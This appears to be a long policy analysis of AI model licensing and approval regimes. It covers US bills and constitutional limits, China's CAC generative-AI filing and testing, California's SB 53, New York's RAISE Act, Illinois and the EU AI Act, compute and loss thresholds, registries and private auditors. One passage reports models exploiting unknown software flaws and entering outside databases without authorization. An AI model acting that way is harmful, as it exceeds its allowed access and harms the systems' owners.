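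Congress had enacted none of these bills by the November elections, and any still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators might introduce their bill as early as mid-September. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Democrats then won both houses. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but President Trump, who said in September that existing powers were adequate, could still veto it.

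### Free speech

Any approval law for AI would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, because models are software that produces text. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. They also expect courts to protect the text that people produce with a model as those people's own speech. The Supreme Court has not decided either question.

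If the First Amendment applies, a licensing law is a prior restraint, a limit on speech before it happens. Courts can accept such a law if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and if the government has to justify each refusal. Drug law instead requires the company to prove that its drug is safe, so a licensing law that copied it word for word could be struck down.

The government's best reply is that it is regulating what the software does. Mark and Scher cite several cases in which courts upheld limits on software for that reason. The argument fits a test of whether a model can break into a network well, but it fits a test of whether the model will write instructions for a biological weapon less well, because the examiner has to judge the content of the text. The government would then have to show that its rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark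 and Scher think national security could qualify, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful dispute resolution to terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an export license to publish the source code of an encryption program. A panel of appeals judges agreed with him in 1999, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants lacked adequate deadlines and court review. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. But the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would invite the same objections because it provides no standard, deadline or appeal.

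### Authority from Congress

An agency also needs clear authority. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own statutes. Mark and Scher concluded in 2025 that no existing agency had the power to approve AI models in general. They doubted that the Defense Production Act could provide it, because Congress wrote the act to secure supplies rather than to keep products off the market. The department tried a different statute for its export controls of June 2026, but withdrew them within weeks.

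Even with a new law, writing the criteria could be slow. Mark and Scher write that White House review of a major rule can take 90 days before publication and another 90 at the end, with 30 to 60 days for public comments in between. These steps could take up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule or answer the comments.

They want Congress to exempt AI approvals from these steps. The exemption would let an agency update its tests as models change, but it would also remove the stage at which small developers can object to a rule that suits large ones. As a compromise, new criteria could take effect at once and expire after a few months unless the agency took comments and confirmed them. Decisions on individual models would not need this process, because they are orders rather than rules.

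### Due process and equal treatment

The Constitution also requires fair procedure before the government takes away something a company is entitled to, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. A developer whose model is already approved has a stronger claim to these protections than one still applying. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be at fault. Mark and Scher suggest licenses that expire unless renewed, so that developers do not acquire a permanent claim. Expiring licenses would help the government withdraw outdated approvals, but they would also give officials a regular chance to ask for favors.

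In a 1908 case over Chicago's seizure of food that inspectors considered rotten, the Supreme Court accepted that the government can act in an emergency and hold the hearing later. The AI Kill Switch Act similarly requires companies to comply before any review. Its weakness is that the secretary can reject a petition by not responding, which would leave a court with no answer to the company's arguments to examine.

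A developer that officials single out might also claim unequal treatment. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of a homeowner's land before it would connect her to the water supply, although it had asked her neighbors for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue even though she belonged to no protected group. Her treatment was easy to compare with her neighbors' because they all wanted the same water connection. In a 2008 case about public employees, the Court warned that such claims fit poorly where officials make subjective, individual judgments. An AI developer would therefore have a better chance of proving favoritism if the agency had to apply a published test to every model than if it had broad discretion.

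## China's review of generative AI services

China's criteria for generative AI services apply to every company, but the government also checks each service before it opens to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has put more than a thousand services through this process since 2023, compared with the handful of American decisions in 2026.

In July 2023, the CAC and six other agencies issued the basic rules, which are available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The rules cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A company that only develops a model or uses one internally is exempt. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang,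 2025) notes that regulators narrowed the April 2023 draft after public comments.

Article 17 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services requires services able to influence public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. It does not explicitly require companies to wait for approval.

### From notice to approval

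The CAC introduced algorithm filing in March 2022 for recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos a user sees. A company had ten working days after launch to report what its algorithm did, so the filing was only a notice. The 2023 measures refer to the same filing, but the CAC also set up a second, much stricter procedure for generative AI.

Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the new procedure, based on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. One of them said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a "dual filing" requirement. A third, lighter procedure covers products that run on a model that has already completed the full filing.

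| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Recommendation and generation algorithms | Public services, including those with newly developed models | Products that directly call a filed model |
| Who handles it | National CAC | Provincial office and national CAC | Local office |
| What happens | Mostly a formality | Officials study documents and test the model | The company registers the product and assesses its security |
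| Usual timing | Within ten working days after launch, under the 2022 rule | Two to five months, before launch | Two to three months |

The durations in the last two columns come from *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025. If Tern, the imaginary developer, trained its own chatbot for Chinese users, it would need the full filing. A travel agency that put Tern's chatbot on its website could then register its product with the local office.

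Scholars disagree about what to call the full filing. Angela Huyue Zhang describes it as a registration because companies do not need a license. Matt Sheehan thinks it works more like licensing because officials withhold their acceptance until the model satisfies them. Zhang's description fits the text of the law, but the lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise described a process closer to Sheehan's account. In Biber and Ruhl's terms, the CAC turned a general permit into a specific one without changing the filing rule's wording.

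### What officials test

A developer submits its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and a report on its own security assessment. It also gives the provincial office test accounts so officials can try the model before the public does. If they dislike the answers, the developer adjusts the model and they test it again. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that outside agencies do the testing. Sources differ on whether provincial offices run tests themselves or just forward the documents to Beijing.

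The CAC does not publish its own tests, but a national standard gives a good idea of them. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since November 1, 2025, supports the filing process and lists 31 risks. The first group, headed "socialist core values", includes inciting subversion of the state, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, and spreading pornography or false information. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

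The developer must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and update it every month. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be free of every listed risk. The developer also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. It must not train on a data source if more than 5 percent of a sample from that source is illegal or "unhealthy".

The standard requires a model to refuse clearly extreme questions and answer all others, so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics. The developer must prepare at least 500 questions of each kind. The questions the model should answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other subjects.

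Applying the numerical pass mark takes a lot of judgment. Examiners have to decide whether an answer harms the national image, for example, and two honest examiners could easily disagree. The overall rate is also a poor measure of any single risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions contained only the minimum of 50 on inciting subversion, a model that failed all 50 but nothing else would score 97.5 percent. The CAC seems very unlikely to accept such a model, so officials probably apply a stricter test than the published one.

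None of the 31 risks specifically covers a model's ability to break into computer networks or help make a biological weapon. Officials might treat some answers on these subjects as a danger to national security, but testing a chatbot's answers is a poor way to find out what an AI agent can do.

The review also mostly does not cover new versions. Qian finds that the registry lists model families, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as a single entry. When a model receives an important update, the standard requires only that the developer have a way to reassess its safety in-house. A jump in hacking ability like the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra might therefore not lead to a new official review.

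### What happens without approval

A company can hardly fail the review officially. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company whose model does not pass changes it and tries again, which can go on for a long time. The measures set no deadline for the regulator and mention no appeal. A developer in its sixth month of testing may have received another request for changes but no refusal that it could challenge.

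A company that launches anyway risks a warning, an order to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspension of the service. App stores also enforce the rules. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), an analysis by two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, reports that a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on July 31, 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect. The store said the apps lacked the permits they needed to operate in China.

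The first stage of a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products by July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所. That is far more than the number of products on the official lists, but the figure covers all kinds of violations, not just missing filings.

### How many services have passed

The latest official count is in 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a CAC notice of November 20. By October 31, 1,245 services had completed the full filing, and local offices had registered another 955 products built on filed models.

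| Year | Services that completed the full filing | Total at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 |
| 2026, to October 31 | 497 | 1,245 |

*Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the totals for 2023 and 2024, and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) gives those for 2025. The average number of services completing the filing each month rose from about 20 in 2024 to 37 in 2025 and 50 in 2026. In September and October 2026, 133 services completed it.

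The CAC has accepted more services every year, so it does not seem to be rationing approvals the way New York's legislature rationed bank charters. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting the full review to high-risk models. Officials seem to have found a way to move faster, but the number of accepted services does not show whether they hired more reviewers, streamlined the process or looked less closely.

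The count also doesn't show how hard it is to complete a filing, because the CAC publishes only successful ones. New York's record is more useful here because it includes failed petitions. The closest figure for China is an estimate by the news outlet 36Kr, cited by Bit Wise, that about 45 percent of the country's 305 models had completed the filing by May 2024. This is not a success rate, because academic institutions had developed 60 of the models and may never have wanted to release them.

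Local subsidies make the count harder to interpret. Qian reports that dozens of cities pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Five provinces, including Beijing and Shanghai, account for more than 80 percent of the models. Some companies may have filed mainly for the money or moved to the city that paid most, much as American companies once looked for the best state in which to get a charter.

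Subsidies also change the relationship between officials and applicants. Many Chinese local governments cite a high number of filings as a sign of innovation, so they have a reason to help applicants get approved rather than keep approvals scarce. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing offers companies one-on-one guidance. That help could be fair, but outsiders cannot check whether some companies get more of it than others.

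### Large, small and foreign companies

ChinaTalk's *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms* found that large companies made up 40 percent of the companies on two lists of successful algorithm filings from the summer of 2023, more than any other size group. It presented this as early evidence that registration favors companies with big compliance teams. The evidence is weak because large companies may have had more to file, and the lists cover algorithm filing, which is easier than the full review.

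The full review burdens small companies more than large ones. A startup has to write as many test questions and maintain as many keywords as Alibaba does, and a five-month delay hurts it more if it has only one product. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud also helped draft the national standard. So did some younger developers, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, but most small companies did not.

Registration reduces this disadvantage for companies that build on somebody else's model, though it makes them dependent on developers that have already passed review. A subsidy may cover much of the cost for companies that build their own. State ownership does not seem necessary to get on the registry, since Qian finds that private companies have dominated it from the start.

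Few foreign companies appear in it, with Tesla as one exception. The measures do not ban foreign services, but the CAC can have them blocked if they break Chinese rules, and foreign investors in AI face separate restrictions. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reported in July that Apple had received approval for its AI features and would reportedly offer them with Baidu and Alibaba. The partnership suggests that a foreign company can enter the market more easily with Chinese models than with its own, but Apple may also have had commercial reasons. Political criteria could exclude many foreign models even if officials treated every applicant alike, because a developer would have to retrain its model to give the answers that the standard requires.

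### Changes in 2025 and 2026

China has added duties for particular kinds of service. A mandatory standard for labeling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, rules for AI that simulates a human personality followed in July 2026. The CAC has also begun to keep a separate list of AI that runs on phones.

*涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, describes a draft regulation from July that would require every internet information service to get approval from the telecommunications authorities. The draft would also let officials ban serious offenders from the business.

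In 2026 the police inspected models and services that had already passed review. 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), a newspaper report of December 6, gives the Ministry of Public Security's findings. Most operators had concentrated on reducing wrong outputs and could not show that they controlled how outputs and data were used. Some had bought security equipment and never used it. The ministry warned that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe, and that a company using a filed model still has to register and assess its own product. The companies had apparently prepared for the review itself, much as Michigan's free bankers had prepared for inspections.

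China is developing a separate approval for models that leave the country. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. The proposed controls would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app, whereas the US Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic treated such access as an export.

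Rules aimed at the most capable models were still plans in early December 2026. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上"安全阀* (2026), a news report, quotes an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, as saying on November 3 that the government was speeding up work on an AI law. The law would come with safety standards for a model's whole life cycle, and developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The official also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under lighter rules.

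The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and several Chinese research institutes, recommends testing models before deployment for dangerous capabilities that could cause widespread harm that is hard to reverse, using thresholds set in advance. These recommendations are not binding, and under the 2023 measures a developer can still train a model with such capabilities and use it internally without filing anything.

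## General rules for all large AI developers in the United States and Europe

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU) have passed laws that impose safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models. None of these laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on one central duty, which is to adopt and publish a safety framework.

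### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations such as multiplications). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks.

A developer that has trained such a model must publish a short report, covering matters such as intended uses, each time it releases a new one. The developer can publish the report at the same time as the model, and no official has to read it first. The developer must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

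Developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for and address catastrophic risks. Roughly, a risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

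New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended act gives oversight to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). The act also requires large developers to file details of their ownership and help pay for the office that oversees them. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) consider the similarities between the New York and California laws more important than the differences. One difference is that New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

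Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a third law on July 6, 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modeled on the other two. Its main addition is an audit. According to KPMG's comparison of the three laws, large developers in Illinois must have an independent third party check their compliance every year. The auditor can find that a company broke its promises, but does not decide whether the company may sell its next model.

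The EU's AI Act reaches further and, since August 2, 2025, has required every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

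A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users. Under a voluntary code of practice, providers should send the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time they release a model, but they don't have to wait for a reply.

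| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, or designation |
| Revenue needed for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | None |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
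| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $1.2 billion. California would have to prove 1,200 separate violations to collect as much.

### What a license would add

A general license would give each developer a legal status that the government could refuse, suspend or revoke. SB 53 creates no such status. If a large developer ignores its own framework, the attorney general can sue for a fine, but the act has no procedure for taking the developer's models off the market.

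Under a license, the state could suspend a developer, and any release during the suspension would be illegal without the state having to show that the particular model was dangerous. Cloud companies and customers could also check a developer's status before doing business with it, so much of the enforcement would happen without a lawsuit.

The power to suspend a license would also give officials more influence over developers. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay a fine of $1 million, but it might make major concessions to avoid a month's suspension. A licensing law would therefore need narrower grounds for action, firmer deadlines and stronger appeal rights than a disclosure law does.

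The EU does not require providers to get approval before they start selling a model, so its regime resembles what Biber and Ruhl call "permitted until prohibited". The Commission can demand documents, test models, fine providers, and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These enforcement powers began only on August 2, 2026, so the EU's duties carried no penalties in their first year. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

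Officials can still show favoritism when they enforce general rules. An attorney general could sue one developer and ignore another that did the same thing, much as New York's attorneys general once left most trusts alone. But the developer would know the rule in advance, and a judge would decide whether the developer had broken it. Anthropic had neither protection when it received the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026.

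### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 follows an approach that its supporters call "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because the companies have most of the technical expertise. The law also gives public bodies some power to check what the companies say. The aim is to produce evidence for later laws, because acting too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave the public exposed.

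Ziosi and colleagues write that risks which had been hypothetical were documented during the year, as models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without authorization. They think California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that it needs more people and organizations able to evaluate models. On this account, the parts of the law that rely on trusting developers were working before the parts meant to check them. They also consider some basic questions unsettled, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed the frameworks have to be.

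*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. One advantage is that it makes developers keep their safety commitments.

Developers write their own commitments, so they can make them too vague to enforce easily. A court could tell if a company broke a promise not to release a model that completes more than two of ten simulated cyberattacks, but it could hardly tell if a company broke a promise to "consider cyber risk where appropriate". Unless customers or the press punish vagueness, the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer it. Vague commitments also make it hard for an auditor to check whether a company followed its own framework.

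California's government has since moved toward setting the standards itself. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations on November 18 for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to meet. Companies would also undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

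These proposals would bring California close to a general license, though how close depends on what happens when a model fails the test. A developer that only had to take the test and publish the result would still decide for itself whether to release the model. If it had to pass, California would in effect have case-by-case approval, with a private testing contractor approving or rejecting each model.

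### The 10^26 threshold

Training compute is an attractive threshold because developers can estimate it before training and nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is. But it is only a proxy for the risk, as were the bonds that backed a free bank's notes.

Dean Ball, who later criticized the June order against Anthropic, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan made this case in detail in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They point out that no research had shown models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be especially dangerous. California's legislators had used that threshold in an earlier bill, SB 1047, to roughly capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it regulated models by size without enough regard to where people used them. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released a preview of o1 and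 the much smaller o1-mini, which could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold.

The evidence became much stronger on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms rather than larger training runs. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

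As a hypothetical example of how this affects each law, a developer with $2 billion in revenue trains model A with 3 × 10^26 operations, model B with 6 × 10^25, and model C with 8 × 10^24.

| | SB 53 and RAISE | EU systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Covered | Covered |
| Model B | Not covered | Covered |
| Model C | Not covered | Covered only if the Commission designates it |

If B turns out to be the most capable of the three, the developer must produce a safety report on A for California but not one on B. It also doesn't have to report an incident that involves only B. The Illinois law follows the same template, so it probably has the same gap.

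The gap is smaller for an established company than for a new one. SB 53 applies to any developer that has ever trained a model above the threshold, so training model A permanently makes this company a frontier developer, and it must publish a framework and protect whistleblowers. A company that trained only models like B would have no duties under the act, however capable those models were.

Kaplan's figures also don't show whether the strongest models were below SB 53's threshold. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" is consistent with larger training runs for Mythos and Fable. If those runs were above the threshold, SB 53 still covered the models that worried officials most in 2026 but missed others that were almost as strong.

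A fixed threshold can become too strict and too loose at the same time. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, so the law gradually covers models that are no longer exceptional. Meanwhile, as algorithms improve, a given ability takes fewer operations, so dangerous models fall below the threshold.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 operations, the EU's figure. That would cover model B now. But if the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model as good as B would take 7.5 × 10^24 operations to train after three years and would fall below the new threshold too.

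The threshold would have to keep changing, and the laws differ in how easily it can be changed. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

It is also hard to decide which operations to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute it used to generate artificial training data, or a run that crashed and restarted from an earlier point. The Commission's guidelines include compute used to generate artificial data. If two states counted differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other, and developers near the threshold would have a reason to choose the most convenient method of counting.

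### Thresholds based on loss or ability

Some researchers want to measure the model instead of the effort that went into it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that under this plan, each laboratory would agree not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

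The plan is meant to slow development, but a legislature could also use loss to decide which models a law covers. Kaplan's main objection would apply there too, because loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, and its o3 had a slightly worse 0.902, but o3 scored 149 on a broad index of ability and GPT-4.5 scored 137. A law that covered models with a loss below 0.89 would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to o3, the stronger model.

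Loss is also easy to manipulate. A developer could change the last part of pretraining so that its model predicted text a little worse, then recover the lost ability through reinforcement learning. Customers wouldn't care about the higher loss, which they never see, but they would notice if the model got worse at writing code. Kaplan therefore expects less manipulation if the threshold is based on tests of the finished model.

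OpenAI has likewise called for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. Capability is closer than compute to what the public worries about, but it is harder to use in a law. Developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and someone has to design a test for every danger that matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that one purpose of regulation is to find out which capabilities are dangerous. If a law applied only after a model had failed a test, evidence collection would start too late.

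### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to companies rather than models. Any company that spent more than a set amount each year on AI research or on computing power would have to follow the rules in all its frontier AI work. They compare this with insurance and finance, where products change quickly and regulators supervise the firm. In 2025 they estimated that perhaps five to ten American companies would be covered.

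Kaplan's data strengthen their case. Anthropic needs fewer operations for each training run, but Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much. A company could therefore train a frontier model with fewer than 10^26 operations and still spend billions of dollars a year on research, and that spending would be hard to hide or reclassify.

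Regulating the company also covers what it does before it releases a model. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had an unreleased model in November that scored 186.3 on its internal index of ability, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. SB 53 requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company-wide rule could apply to every internal model and could also require precautions not tied to any one model, such as guarding secret algorithms or watching for sabotage by employees.

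The approach can miss risks from small companies. Tern, the imaginary developer with sixty employees, might spend $50 million and produce a model that is good at hacking hospitals, perhaps by training it on the answers of a larger model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly want to learn about the newest risks, which will usually appear first at the biggest developers. Tern matters less for that purpose, even though its model could still harm hospitals.

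A legislature could cover both cases with two triggers, annual spending and a short list of dangerous abilities. The second would put a developer of any size under the rules. SB 53 already includes a company-level test, revenue, but its heaviest duties apply only to developers that have both high revenue and a large training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the training-run requirement.

### Registration

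Most of these rules depend on officials knowing who the developers are. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, proposed a national registry of large AI models. Developers would give the government basic information about each model in confidence, such as its size, how they trained it and what it can do.

A registry would record models without the government having to approve them, but it would be the natural basis for a general license. Once every large model has an entry, a legislature can set conditions for staying on the list and forbid companies to sell access to unlisted models. When the outside researcher found the flaw in Tern's model, an agency with such a registry could have suspended the entry, and the cloud company hosting the model would have had to switch it off. The agency still could not have shut down copies that people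 had already downloaded.

General incorporation worked in much the same way, but officials often only filed the papers. An AI registry would have the same weakness if it had no staff to read the entries.

### Private regulators

Hadfield has also proposed a way to supply that staff from outside government. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), she and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, describe a system in which the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a limit on how often models help with serious crimes, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would check the regulators' results and revoke the licenses of those that fail.

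Private regulators could pay salaries closer to those of the AI companies and would compete to find cheaper and better tests. The government would not have to rewrite its rules whenever the technology changed, because the goal would stay the same even as the methods changed.

California has adopted part of this idea, and Hadfield was among the experts who advised on its November recommendations. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws that Newsom signed on September 9. They will bring California closer to licensing AI auditors than to licensing developers. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers.

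Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by the legal website Just Security, argue for constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier models, which outsiders should be able to verify, report and audit. An auditor can check whether a company followed a procedure more easily than whether its model is safe. But a company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model, so process audits have to be combined with tests of the model.

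The obvious objection to private regulators is that developers will choose the most lenient one, as companies once chose to incorporate in New Jersey or Delaware. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, provides good evidence for this worry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

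The pressure on AI auditors could be worse than on auditors in Gujarat, who could look for another factory if they lost a client, because AI auditors would have so few clients. If two firms shared ten developers equally, a firm that lost one developer would lose a fifth of its clients.

The same remedies would help with AI, but they conflict with Hadfield and Clark's plan. If the state assigns regulators at random, developers can't reward the best ones with more business, and much of the competition disappears. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch lenient regulators by watching outcomes. That can work for common harms such as fraud, where a bad regulator's clients would soon have more fraud cases than other developers. It works poorly for catastrophes, because a careless regulator and a careful one may both have a perfect record until the first disaster.

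For the most dangerous abilities, then, the state probably has to assign the auditor or repeat some of the tests itself. Kaplan describes another option that Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted, which is to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. They would see unreleased models that an annual audit might miss. But if the company can end the arrangement, it has the same power over the evaluators as the factories had over their auditors.

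### The cost of compliance

*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from Engine, a group that represents startups, argues that the template shared by California, New York and Illinois may suit the largest developers but should worry everyone else. Frameworks, audits and incident reports cost about the same for a small company as for a large one.

A rough calculation suggests that the burden of compliance depends on where the compute threshold is. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. Compliance costs of $2 million would add 1.4 percent to the cost of that run. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, so the same compliance costs would add 14 percent. A lower threshold covers more of the capable models, but it also covers companies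 that find the duties much harder to afford.

The revenue test in the state laws is a sensible answer to this. A startup that used more than 10^26 operations would have to publish its short reports and disclose incidents, but it wouldn't need a full framework until its revenue reached $500 million a year. The EU's systemic-risk duties have no such test, so all of them would apply to Tern if it used more than 10^25 operations.

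Engine is mostly concerned about companies that build on other developers' models. SB 53 imposes no direct duties on these companies, and better information about a model's risks may help them. They could still be harmed indirectly if developers raised prices or withdrew models, although $2 million spread over a large developer's customers is not much. The objection will be more serious if California makes outside testing compulsory at every stage, since repeated tests cost far more than publishing a document.

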